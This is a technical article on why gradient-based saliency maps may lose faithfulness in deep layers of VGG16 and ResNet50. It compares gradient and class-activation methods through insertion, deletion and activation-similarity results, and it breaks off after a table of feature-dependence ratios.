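# Why gradient-based saliency maps lose faithfulness in deep convolutional layers

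## How gradient maps and class activation maps are computed

A saliency map is an array that scores each position in an image by its importance to an image classifier for one class. Much of the literature calls it an attribution map. If a network classifies a photograph of a dog on a lawn as "dog", the map for that class might give high scores to the muzzle and ears. It might also give high scores to the grass, which could suggest that too many of the dogs in the training data were photographed on grass.

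Most saliency maps for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, come from two families of methods. Gradient methods differentiate the class score with respect to the pixels. Class activation methods take a weighted sum of the grids of numbers that a late layer produces and enlarge the result to the size of the image. The two can rank the pixels of the same image very differently. One complaint against gradient methods is that their maps lose faithfulness in deep layers, meaning roughly that they stop matching what drives the network's computation. Some measurements support this complaint, but they don't establish whether the fault lies in the gradients or in how researchers compare the maps. Distinguishing these explanations requires some detail about how each map is computed.

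### From pixels to feature maps

A convolutional network is a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, typically 3×3, across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, then sets the negative values to zero. Each number in a feature map is the activation of one unit. Between groups of convolutions, pooling layers shrink the grids by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 square.

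Most of the evidence on gradient maps and deep activations comes from two older networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, which both take images of 224×224 pixels. VGG16 has five blocks of convolutions, each followed by a pooling layer. Its activation grids shrink from block to block, while each unit's receptive field (the patch of the image that can affect its activation) grows.

| Last convolution of | Grid | Feature maps | Pixels per grid position | Receptive field |
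|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 224×224 | 64 | 1×1 | 5×5 |
| Block 2 | 112×112 | 128 | 2×2 | 14×14 |
| Block 3 | 56×56 | 256 | 4×4 | 40×40 |
| Block 4 | 28×28 | 512 | 8×8 | 92×92 |
| Block 5 | 14×14 | 512 | 16×16 | 196×196 |

The last column comes from simple arithmetic. Each 3×3 convolution widens the receptive field by two steps, and each pooling layer widens it by one and then doubles the step size in pixels. By block 5, a single unit depends on most of the image, although its position in the grid nominally stands for a square of 16×16 pixels. In ResNet50, the last convolutional layer has 2,048 feature maps of 7×7, each position stands for 32×32 pixels, and the receptive field is wider than the image. The points where resolution changes are natural places to take feature maps from. *Poly-CAM* (2022), a method that builds sharper class activation maps from several depths, takes its VGG16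 feature maps from the five layers in the table.

The classification head follows the last convolutional layer and turns its feature maps into one score per class. VGG16 and ResNet50 have different heads, which matters for class activation maps. VGG16 flattens its final feature maps into one vector and passes it through fully connected layers, so the head can treat the top left of the image differently from the bottom right. ResNet50 averages each feature map to a single number (global average pooling) and applies one linear layer to the 2,048 averages. In both networks, a softmax function converts the class scores into probabilities that sum to one.

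### Maps from gradients at the pixels

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, before the softmax. The plain gradient map, which some tables list simply as "Saliency", is the size of the derivative at each pixel:

$$M_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed the gradient map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they also used it to initialize an algorithm that separates objects from their background. Computing the map takes one backward pass. Backpropagation starts from the class score and multiplies the derivatives of successive layers until it reaches the pixels. Each ReLU contributes a factor of 1 if its input was positive and 0 if it was not. The product measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed by a tiny amount, which *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual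 Attribution* (2026) calls local sensitivity. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the method keeps the largest in absolute value.

A tiny amount may be too little to reveal anything, and the other two gradient methods respond to that by taking the derivative in more than one place. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, starts from a baseline image $x'$, often black, and moves in a straight line to the input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance each pixel has travelled:

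$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Implementations approximate the integral with a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred points. When the integral is exact, the scores of all pixels add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, the class score of the image minus that of the baseline.

SmoothGrad, also from 2017, stays near the input. It adds Gaussian noise to the image $n$ times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages:

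$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x)=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_m)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_m\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Implementations differ in whether they take absolute values before averaging, after averaging, or not at all. The choice can change how pixels rank, since a pixel with a large negative derivative comes first when absolute values are used and last when they are not.

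### One function, three answers

A function of a single variable is enough to make the methods disagree. Take

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

at $x=2$, with baseline 0. The function rises with slope 1 until $x=1$ and stays flat at the value 1 from there on. So $f(0)=0$ and $f(2)=1$, and the input has plainly made a difference to the output.

The plain gradient at $x=2$ is 0 because the function is flat there, so a map built from this gradient would show the input as unimportant.

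Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals $f(2)-f(0)$ as it should.

SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 averages the slope at points scattered around 2. The slope is 1 at points below 1 and 0 elsewhere. A point falls below 1 when the noise is below −1, which happens with probability 0.159, so the SmoothGrad score is about 0.16.

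Each of these numbers is correct for what its formula defines, but they depend on settings. With a baseline of 1.5, the path would have run entirely over the flat part and Integrated Gradients would have returned 0. SmoothGrad gives about 0.02 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 2, and it never exceeds ½ at any noise level. The scores also have different units, since SmoothGrad measures an average slope and Integrated Gradients measures a share of a change in output. This matters less when an evaluation uses only the order of the pixels, as the masking tests below do.

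### Class activation maps

Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) for networks that end, like ResNet50, in global average pooling and one linear layer. Let $A_k(i,j)$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of the last convolutional layer, $N$ the number of positions, and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

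$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac1N\sum_{i,j}A_k(i,j)=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_k(i,j)}_{\mathrm{CAM}_c(i,j)}$$

Swapping the two sums is the whole trick. The inner sum is the class activation map, and its average over positions is the class score, with no approximation anywhere. (The original sums over positions where *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an application of the method, averages. The constant factor leaves the ranking alone.)

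For example, a network might have two feature maps on a 2×2 grid. The first has activation 4 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. The second has activation 2 in the top right and bottom left corners and 0 elsewhere. Both average to 1. If the class weights are 1 and −½, the class score is ½, and the class activation map is 4 in the top left, −1 in the top right and bottom left, and 0 in the bottom right. These four values also average to ½, the class score.

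VGG16 has no such linear layer after an average, so the formula does not apply to it without rebuilding the head. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues presented in *Grad-CAM* (2016), removes the restriction by computing the weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)},\qquad L_c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A_k\Big)$$

In a network with global average pooling, the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to $A_k(i,j)$ is $w_k^c/N$ at every position. Grad-CAM then reproduces the original class activation map up to a constant factor and the final ReLU. In the toy case, it returns 1 in the top left corner and 0 in the other three. The ReLU erases the difference between the positions that counted against the class and the one that had no effect, so any test that ranks every position must break the tie.

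Grad-CAM is also a gradient method, so the usual contrast between "gradient maps" and "class activation maps" is a little misleading. Grad-CAM backpropagates the class score only through the classification head, to the last convolutional layer, and then averages the resulting gradients over positions. A plain gradient map requires backpropagating further, through every convolution, ReLU and pooling layer, down to the pixels.

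*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 methods, notes that most class activation methods share the form $h(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k)$, where $h$ is usually a ReLU. They differ mainly in how they estimate the weights $\alpha_k^c$, which layer they use and how they evaluate the map. Grad-CAM++ computes its weights from a weighted combination of the positive gradients, which helps when an image contains several objects of the same class. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, masks the image with it, and uses the masked image's class score as that feature map's weight. This requires one forward pass per feature map, or 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet50.

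A class activation map starts at the resolution of the layer it comes from, and interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image. A map from the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 196 values for 50,176 pixels, and one from ResNet50 has only 49. A gradient map has a separate value for every pixel.

### Faithfulness, and how masking tests it

Selvaraju and colleagues define a visualisation's faithfulness as its ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. They expected a trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability, since the only fully faithful explanation might be a complete description of the network, which nobody could read. To test faithfulness, they covered patches of each image, recorded how much the score changed for each patch, and compared the resulting occlusion map with the maps from several methods. On 2,510 images, Grad-CAM agreed with the occlusion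 maps better than three earlier methods, whose correlations ranged from 0.168 to 0.220.

A faithful map may look wrong to a person. If the classifier relies on the lawn to recognize a dog, a faithful map marks the lawn. Eshghi and colleagues warn that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful, so a crisp outline of the dog does not by itself show that the map is faithful.

Insertion and deletion turn the occlusion idea into a score for a whole ranking. Both replace some of the pixels with those of a reference image, which might be a constant colour or a blurred copy of the original, and record the probability of the class. Insertion keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so a good map should restore a high probability from a small part of the image. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, and here a good map should make the probability collapse early. Zhang and McMillan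 (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, write the two scores as averages over a set $\mathcal Q$ of fractions:

$$V_{\mathrm{Ins}}=\frac1{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal Q}\phi\big(x\otimes l_q(M)\big),\qquad V_{\mathrm{Del}}=\frac1{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal Q}\phi\big(x\otimes u_q(M)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability of the class, $l_q(M)$ and $u_q(M)$ are the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked fraction $q$ of the pixels in map $M$, and $x\otimes S$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced. Suppose the fractions are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. If replacing the lowest-ranked pixels gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, the map's insertion score is their mean, 0.69. If replacing the highest-ranked pixels gives 0.50, 0.20, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, its deletion score is 0.17. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

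Deletion and insertion scores often disagree. Zhang and McMillan compared methods on VGG16 with photographs from ImageNet, the large image collection that researchers usually train and test such networks on. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score, 0.039, and would rank as the most faithful method on that measure alone, but it also had the worst insertion score, 0.098. Grad-CAM scored 0.102 on deletion and 0.453 on insertion. For Integrated Gradients, the class probability stayed low on average whether they replaced the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first.

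The scores also depend on the protocol. Zhang and McMillan use a reference of constant zeros, which is not necessarily black. For these classifiers, preprocessing subtracts ImageNet's average colour from each image, so zeros filled in afterwards amount to a mid-grey. When they built and scored maps from one of their own methods with a blurred reference instead of a zero one, the insertion score rose from 0.487 to 0.628. They therefore recomputed every map in their comparison on the same images and with the same reference. Scores from different papers' tables are not directly comparable.

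### Inside the network

Both masking scores measure only external faithfulness, which is the agreement between a map's ranking and the effect of masking on the network's output. Zhang and McMillan call this output faithfulness. Their paper mainly argues that a network can classify a masked image correctly using different internal features from those that supported its prediction on the original image.

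They demonstrated this with an extreme case, in which an optimiser searched directly for masks with a high insertion score instead of taking a ranking from an attribution method. On VGG16 it reached a score of 0.729, far above Grad-CAM, but the maps were scattered fragments. When started from an entirely black image, which contains no evidence for any class, the same procedure made VGG16 predict the requested class in 94.7% of attempts. Evidently, a model can produce a high insertion score through a computation quite unlike the original one.

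Internal faithfulness is the property that such a case lacks. In practice it means closeness between the activations for the masked image and those for the original. The measurement is simple enough. The researchers run the original image through the network and store the activations $h^\ell$ at layer $\ell$. They run the masked images of the insertion test and store $\tilde h^\ell$. Then they compare the two by mean squared error and by cosine similarity:

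$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(h^\ell_j-\tilde h^\ell_j\big)^2,\qquad \cos=\frac{h^\ell\cdot\tilde h^\ell}{\lVert h^\ell\rVert\,\lVert\tilde h^\ell\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of activations in the layer. The mean squared error registers any change in the values. Cosine similarity registers only a change in their proportions: if masking halved every activation, the cosine would stay at 1 while the error rose. The error also grows with the typical size of the activations, which varies from layer to layer, so an error at one depth is not comparable with an error at another.

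Similar activations are only a rough sign that the computation has been preserved. Activations can change in directions that the classification head ignores, or change only slightly in a direction that strongly affects its output. Zhang and McMillan therefore added a second check. On the original image, they set feature maps of the last block to zero one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those feature maps held at zero and divided the new score by the old to get a ratio, $\rho$. A value near 1 means that the masked images produce the class without the features that supported the original prediction. Their optimised masks had a $\rho$ of 0.793 on VGG16, against 0.357 to 0.424 for the other methods in the main comparison. Zeroing the same number of feature maps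 at random barely changed the scores, so the drop in score depended on which feature maps were zeroed.

Neither measure has a threshold for calling a method faithful. Masking an image always changes the activations to some degree, and Zhang and McMillan accept that their measures can only rank methods against each other.

### Two meanings of "in deep layers"

The claim that gradient maps lose faithfulness "in deep layers" can mean two things, and the evidence for them is different.

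On the first reading, a researcher computes gradients at the input pixels, masks the image according to the resulting map, and measures how the activations in deeper layers change. Zhang and McMillan did this at five depths in VGG16 and four in ResNet50. They found that masks from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad moved the last block's activations further from their original values than masks from class activation maps did. The layer-by-layer evidence on gradient maps comes from this one preprint and these two networks.

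On the second reading, the map comes from a deep layer. The researcher differentiates with respect to the activations of, say, block 5, combines the feature maps into a single grid, and enlarges it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows how such gradient maps change with depth. They become smoother, which the paper attributes to enlarging ever smaller grids, and they stay on the same object through most of the network. At the last convolutional layer, the high scores spread over a larger part of the image. However, those maps trace how training images influence a prediction, not how pixels influence a class score, so they show what deep maps look like but provide little evidence about their faithfulness.

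Class activation maps are computed from a deep layer, and Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau showed that most methods of this family can give high scores to parts of an image that the model has no access to. They derived the result for Grad-CAM on a simple, untrained masked network and tested it on a trained network similar to VGG16. This could happen because Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for all its positions, so a position that the classification head ignores still receives a score if its activation is high.

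The two readings also differ on causes. Backpropagation to the pixels passes through every layer, while backpropagation to block 5 passes only through the head. On the second reading, gradients pick up errors as they pass back through the layers, so gradient methods should do better at deeper layers, where maps largely avoid those errors. At the last layer of a network like ResNet50, multiplying gradients by activations yields the class activation map itself. Zhang and McMillan's comparison does not separate the two readings, because it takes gradient maps from the pixels and class activation maps from a late layer, so the formula and the layer change together.

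## How far masked images move the network's activations

Masks from pixel gradients disturb the late activations of VGG16 and ResNet50 more than masks from class activation maps do. The claim that gradient-based maps lose faithfulness in deep layers also requires this gap to grow with depth, and Zhang and McMillan's results on that are mixed. The gap is already large after two convolutions. Between there and the last block, it widens for Integrated Gradients and narrows for SmoothGrad, while for plain gradients the direction depends on the network.

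### What they measured

In the second version of their preprint, from December 2025, Zhang and McMillan tested both networks on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, and on CUB-200-2011, which contains only birds, from 200 species, so a classifier has to rely on fine details of plumage and shape. They used 3,000 validation images per network, and each map explained the network's top prediction for the unmasked image. They ran eleven published attribution methods, including the three gradient methods, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM.

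They recorded VGG16's activations after the ReLU that follows the last convolution in each of its five blocks. For ResNet50, they recorded activations at the end of each of its four stages, whose grids shrink from 56×56 to 7×7. They averaged the mean squared error and the cosine similarity along the insertion sequence.

They do not list the masking levels behind these averages (presumably the five fractions from 10 to 90 percent that they use elsewhere) or give separate figures for each level. An average can hide how similarity changes as more of the image is masked. Suppose one map's masked images have cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 as the masked share grows, and another map's have 0.70, 0.62, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.43. Both average 0.56, but masking with the first map leaves the activations largely intact until half the image is gone, while masking with the second disturbs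 them at once. That difference matters when judging whether a map finds the important pixels.

They also don't state whether they ranked pixels by signed or absolute Integrated Gradients scores, or which baseline they used. The figures for Integrated Gradients therefore describe one implementation, and a different choice of ranking or baseline might do better or worse. Suppose four pixels have scores of 6, 1, −1 and −5, and the insertion test keeps two of them. A signed ranking keeps the pixels with 6 and 1. A ranking by absolute size keeps those with 6 and −5, so the masked image retains the pixel that counts most heavily against the class. The baseline matters because each score contains the factor $x_i-x'_i$. With a black baseline, black pixels score exactly zero, however much the network relies on them. With a baseline of zeros after preprocessing, the same happens to mid-grey pixels.

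### The gap at both ends of the network

The table gives the mean squared error, then the cosine similarity, for the earliest and deepest layers that Zhang and McMillan measured. Lower errors and higher cosines mean activations closer to the original.

| Method | VGG16, ImageNet: block 1 | VGG16, ImageNet: block 5 | VGG16, birds: block 1 | VGG16, birds: block 5 | ResNet50, birds: stage 1 | ResNet50, birds: stage 4 |
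|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.834 / 0.682 | 0.755 / 0.537 | 0.585 / 0.710 | 0.461 / 0.759 | 0.021 / 0.834 | 0.326 / 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.762 / 0.714 | 0.573 / 0.640 | 0.549 / 0.730 | 0.355 / 0.813 | 0.020 / 0.834 | 0.320 / 0.826 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.733 / 0.505 | 0.862 / 0.491 | 0.982 / 0.588 | 0.596 / 0.708 | 0.032 / 0.754 | 0.426 / 0.762 |
| Plain gradient | 2.451 / 0.448 | 0.984 / 0.370 | 1.507 / 0.505 | 0.824 / 0.588 | 0.039 / 0.704 | 0.611 / 0.648 |
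| Integrated Gradients | 3.164 / 0.441 | 1.173 / 0.260 | 2.157 / 0.450 | 1.438 / 0.266 | 0.044 / 0.692 | 0.833 / 0.510 |

The last stage of ResNet50 shows the same pattern on ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM++ has an error of 0.495 and a cosine of 0.708, while Integrated Gradients has an error of 0.817 and a cosine of 0.485.

Among the three gradient methods, SmoothGrad disturbs the activations least in every column, followed by plain gradients and then Integrated Gradients. But the differences within each family are also large. At the last block of VGG16 on ImageNet, SmoothGrad scores 0.046 lower than Grad-CAM in cosine similarity, while Grad-CAM scores 0.103 lower than Grad-CAM++. It would be hard to tell from these three scores alone that the important divide is between SmoothGrad and the other two.

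Still, in all three settings in the table and at every depth, the eight other published methods have higher cosine similarities than any of the three gradient methods. The eight include RISE and Extremal Perturbation, which are not class activation methods. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the class score the network gives the masked image. Extremal Perturbation uses gradient descent to find a smooth mask of a fixed area that keeps the class score high. At the last block of VGG16 on ImageNet, their cosine similarities are 0.561 and 0.583, both slightly above Grad-CAM's.

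Extremal Perturbation backpropagates gradients through the whole network, as a plain gradient map does, yet its masks leave the activations about as close to the original as Grad-CAM's do. A long backward pass is therefore not enough by itself to produce a poor mask. This doesn't show that plain gradient maps are faithful, because Extremal Perturbation takes many gradient steps under a smoothness constraint, while a plain gradient map takes only one derivative.

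### Insertion and deletion point in opposite directions

Zhang and McMillan scored the same maps on the network's output. Each cell below gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

| Method | VGG16, ImageNet | ResNet50, ImageNet | VGG16, birds | ResNet50, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.102 | 0.563 / 0.139 | 0.728 / 0.079 | 0.612 / 0.098 |
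| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 / 0.119 | 0.553 / 0.142 | 0.718 / 0.093 | 0.610 / 0.096 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 / 0.075 | 0.395 / 0.117 | 0.638 / 0.047 | 0.514 / 0.060 |
| Plain gradient | 0.210 / 0.076 | 0.257 / 0.125 | 0.498 / 0.043 | 0.339 / 0.082 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 / 0.039 | 0.154 / 0.065 | 0.097 / 0.033 | 0.118 / 0.050 |

Every gradient method scores worse than both class activation methods on insertion in all four settings, and better than both on deletion. The absolute differences are much smaller on deletion because those scores are already close to zero, which leaves little room for improvement. On VGG16 with ImageNet photographs, SmoothGrad's insertion score is 25% lower than Grad-CAM's and its deletion score is 26% lower, so it is hard to tell from these numbers which of the two gives the better ranking.

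This matters for the activation tables because they follow only the insertion sequence, the test in which other methods outperform gradient methods. The two results are also closely related, because if a masked image no longer gives the network any reason to predict "dog", the network's late activations must have changed a good deal. In each of the settings above, the three gradient methods rank in the same order on insertion as on final-layer cosine similarity.

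Nobody has published a matching table for the deletion images, where, by contrast, a larger shift in activations would be better. If a map ranks the right pixels first, removing them should disrupt the original computation and move the activations as far as possible. Given their deletion scores, gradient maps might well do better than class activation maps on this measure.

### Why raw errors say little about depth

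For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the errors in VGG16 are 0.834, 3.729, 10.087, 3.100 and 0.755 from block 1 to block 5. They give the strange impression that the masked image's activations go badly wrong in the middle of the network and then recover.

Most of that hump probably comes from the size of the activations. Let $E$ be the mean square of the original activations in a layer, and let $r$ be the length of the masked image's activation vector divided by the length of the original's. Then for a single masked image

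$$\mathrm{MSE}=E\,(1+r^2-2r\cos)$$

The bracket measures how the activations have changed, while the factor $E$ measures only how large they were originally. Doubling all of a layer's activations and halving the next layer's weights would leave the network's function unchanged but make the error at that layer four times as large.

Blocks 3 and 5 are close to a natural experiment, because Grad-CAM's cosine similarity is practically the same in both (0.541 and 0.537) while its error is 13 times larger at block 3. In ResNet50, the later layers have the larger error instead. On the bird photographs, Grad-CAM's errors are 0.021, 0.020 and 0.011 in the first three stages and 0.326 in the fourth, but its cosine similarity is nearly the same in the first stage (0.834) and the fourth (0.822). The thirtyfold increase in error from the third stage to the fourth is therefore no reason to think that something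 goes wrong in the fourth stage.

Cosine similarity removes the factor $E$, but it isn't perfectly comparable between layers either. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so even two unrelated activation vectors have a positive cosine, whose size depends on how many units are active. If each unit is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, two unrelated vectors have a cosine of about $p$, or 0.5 when half the units are active and 0.1 when a tenth are. The deeper layers of these networks usually have sparser activations, so a completely disrupted computation could have a lower cosine at block 5 than at block 1. It is safer to measure how far a gradient method falls behind Grad-CAM at the same layer, although a sparser layer also leaves more room for a gap.

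### Does the gap grow?

The next table shows Grad-CAM's cosine similarity minus each gradient method's, using Zhang and McMillan's figures. Columns 1 to 5 are the blocks of VGG16 or the stages of ResNet50.

| Setting | Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.241 | 0.176 | 0.136 | 0.153 | 0.277 |
| | Plain gradient | 0.234 | 0.185 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.167 |
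| | SmoothGrad | 0.177 | 0.124 | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| VGG16, birds | Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.229 | 0.175 | 0.276 | 0.493 |
| | Plain gradient | 0.205 | 0.172 | 0.101 | 0.134 | 0.171 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.122 | 0.086 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| ResNet50, birds | Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.146 | 0.312 | – |
| | Plain gradient | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.174 | – |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.052 | 0.060 | – |

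On ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs, the three gaps change in the same directions as they do with birds. From the first measured layer to the last, the gap for Integrated Gradients widens in all four settings and the gap for SmoothGrad narrows in all four. The gap for plain gradients widens on ResNet50 and narrows on VGG16.

The first column matters at least as much as the last, because the gap for plain gradients and SmoothGrad on VGG16 is widest at block 1. That block ends only two convolutions above the pixels, where each unit depends on a 5×5 patch of the image. Every method replaces the same number of pixels at each masking level, so a difference this early must come from which pixels they replace and how those pixels are arranged in the image, with almost no contribution from depth.

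The widening gap between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM is hard to dismiss on the bird photographs, where it roughly doubles on both networks. The evidence is much weaker for VGG16 on ImageNet. With the average cosines converted to angles, Integrated Gradients is 16.8 degrees further from the original than Grad-CAM at block 1 and 17.4 degrees further at block 5, an increase of only 0.6 degrees.

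The results also depend slightly on the choice of Grad-CAM as the reference. With Grad-CAM++ instead, Integrated Gradients still falls further behind and SmoothGrad still catches up in the three settings above, but the gap for plain gradients on VGG16 no longer narrows. That gap is 0.266 at block 1 and 0.270 at block 5 on ImageNet, and 0.225 at both blocks on the bird images. I would not draw conclusions from the direction in which the plain-gradient gap changes on VGG16.

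Squared errors can also help within a single layer, where dividing a method's error by Grad-CAM's roughly cancels the factor $E$. On VGG16 with ImageNet photographs, the error for Integrated Gradients is 3.8 times Grad-CAM's at block 1, 1.4 times at block 3 and 1.6 times at block 5. On the birds, the ratio falls from 3.7 at the first block to 3.1 at the last. It rises only on ResNet50, from 2.1 to 2.6. So on VGG16, the relative error of Integrated Gradients shrinks with depth while its cosine gap widens.

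The formula above explains how both can happen. As masking weakens the activations, $r$ approaches zero and the error approaches $E$, whatever the cosine is. If masking halves the length of the activation vector, a cosine of 0.54 gives an error of 0.71$E$, and a cosine of 0.26 gives 0.99$E$. The second pattern resembles the original much less, yet its error is only 1.4 times as large. Because squared error separates patterns poorly once most of the signal has gone, the cosine is the better guide at the last block. But the claim that the gap grows on VGG16 is not strong, because it reverses when the measure changes.

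### Do early deviations compound?

Zhang and McMillan trace the deviations in deep layers, including block 5, back to the first layers, where replacing pixels changes the activations. Later layers take these altered activations as input, so the deviations build up on the way to the classification head.

The tables fit the claim about the starting point well. The methods that disturb block 1 most are broadly the ones that disturb block 5 most, and the gradient methods already do worse at block 1. There is less support for the claim that deviations build up. If the deviations of gradient masks steadily compounded, their gap to Grad-CAM should grow from block to block, but on VGG16 it shrinks over the first three blocks for all three gradient methods, on both collections of photographs. The activations for SmoothGrad's masked bird images even get closer to those for the originals with depth,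 with cosine similarity rising from 0.588 at block 1 to 0.708 at block 5.

Later layers can also shrink a deviation. In max pooling, changing one of the smaller values in a square has no effect on the output unless the new value exceeds the maximum. A unit that responds to a whole wing may respond almost as strongly when some of the wing's pixels are missing. The average figures include both deviations that grow in later layers and deviations that fade. Overall, the evidence seems to me to show that early deviations carry forward, but that they compound mainly for Integrated Gradients in the later blocks.

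### Batch normalization and the jump in ResNet50

ResNet50's errors are tiny in the first three stages. On the bird photographs, they range from 0.011 to 0.044 for the five methods above, compared with 0.320 to 0.833 in the last stage. Zhang and McMillan attribute the small early values to batch normalization, which compresses the scale of the activations and makes the differences between methods hard to see until the last stage.

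Batch normalization follows each convolution in ResNet50. It subtracts a mean from every feature map, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. After training, the network uses fixed values, so each feature map gets the same linear rescaling for every image, masked or not.

A fixed rescaling can shrink errors, but it cannot detect masking and correct the activations for it. The other columns support this. In the first stage, Integrated Gradients already has a cosine of 0.692, against 0.834 for Grad-CAM, and its error of 0.044 is about twice Grad-CAM's 0.021. Plotting all four stages on a single axis would hide these differences. Batch normalization is therefore a reasonable explanation for the scale of the early errors, but it gives no reason to think that gradient masks do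 little harm in the early stages and a lot in the last.

### Clipping early and late layers

The best evidence that early layers matter comes from an experiment on a different kind of mask. Zhang and McMillan added a rule called ClipGrad to their insertion optimiser to stop it from driving activations away from their original values.

ClipGrad acts during the backward pass. At each chosen layer it compares every activation $\tilde h_j$ for the masked image with the original value $h_j$, and looks at the gradient $\gamma_j$ of the optimiser's loss. In the variant they used for this experiment, the filtered gradient is

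$$\tilde\gamma_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \gamma_j\le 0 \text{ and } \tilde h_j>h_j,\ \text{ or } \gamma_j>0 \text{ and } \tilde h_j\le h_j\\ \gamma_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent raises an activation when its gradient is negative. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 on the original image and 3 on the masked one. ClipGrad sets the gradient to zero if the optimiser would push the activation up to 4, but leaves the gradient unchanged if the optimiser would pull the activation back towards 2.

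They then varied which layers of VGG16 the rule applied to. Their layer numbers run to 30, but VGG16 has only 13 convolutions, so the numbering evidently also counts ReLUs and pooling layers. On that numbering, layers 1–4 correspond roughly to block 1, and layers 16–30 to blocks 4 and 5.

| Layers with clipping | Error, block 5 | Cosine, block 5 | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.619 | 0.344 | 0.729 | 0.185 |
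| 1–4 | 0.610 | 0.664 | 0.550 | 0.114 |
| 1–8 | 0.584 | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.113 |
| 1–16 | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.525 | 0.113 |
| 16–30 | 0.717 | 0.603 | 0.430 | 0.069 |
| All | 0.545 | 0.688 | 0.512 | 0.117 |

Clipping in only the first four layers brings the last block almost as close to its original state as clipping in every layer. It also works better than clipping in the entire second half of the network, even though that half includes the layer where the result was measured. This is good evidence that a mask's effect on the early layers largely determines its effect on later ones.

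However, clipping only the late layers also works, if less well than clipping only layers 1–4. It cuts the error from 3.619 to 0.717, which is 94% of the reduction from clipping everywhere, compared with 98% for layers 1–4. The gap is larger for cosine similarity, where clipping the late layers gives 75% of the improvement and clipping the early layers gives 93%.

More importantly, none of these masks came from a gradient map. An optimiser that takes a hundred steps at each masking level can exploit the network in ways that a single ranking of the pixels cannot, and ClipGrad restrains that search, which a plain gradient map doesn't involve. The experiment supports the general idea that early deviations carry forward, but it can't establish that repairing the gradients in the early layers would eliminate the deviations of gradient masks at block 5. Testing that would require applying a similar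 filter while computing the gradient map itself, then repeating the activation measurements.

### Moved activations without a new route

Zhang and McMillan's second internal check is more favourable to gradient methods. A low $\rho$ means that the masked images still depend on the feature maps behind the original prediction. The results below are for ImageNet, with 3,000 images per network.

| Method | $\rho$, VGG16 | $\rho$, ResNet50 |
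|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.358 | 0.421 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.347 | 0.388 |
| Plain gradient | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.357 | 0.335 |

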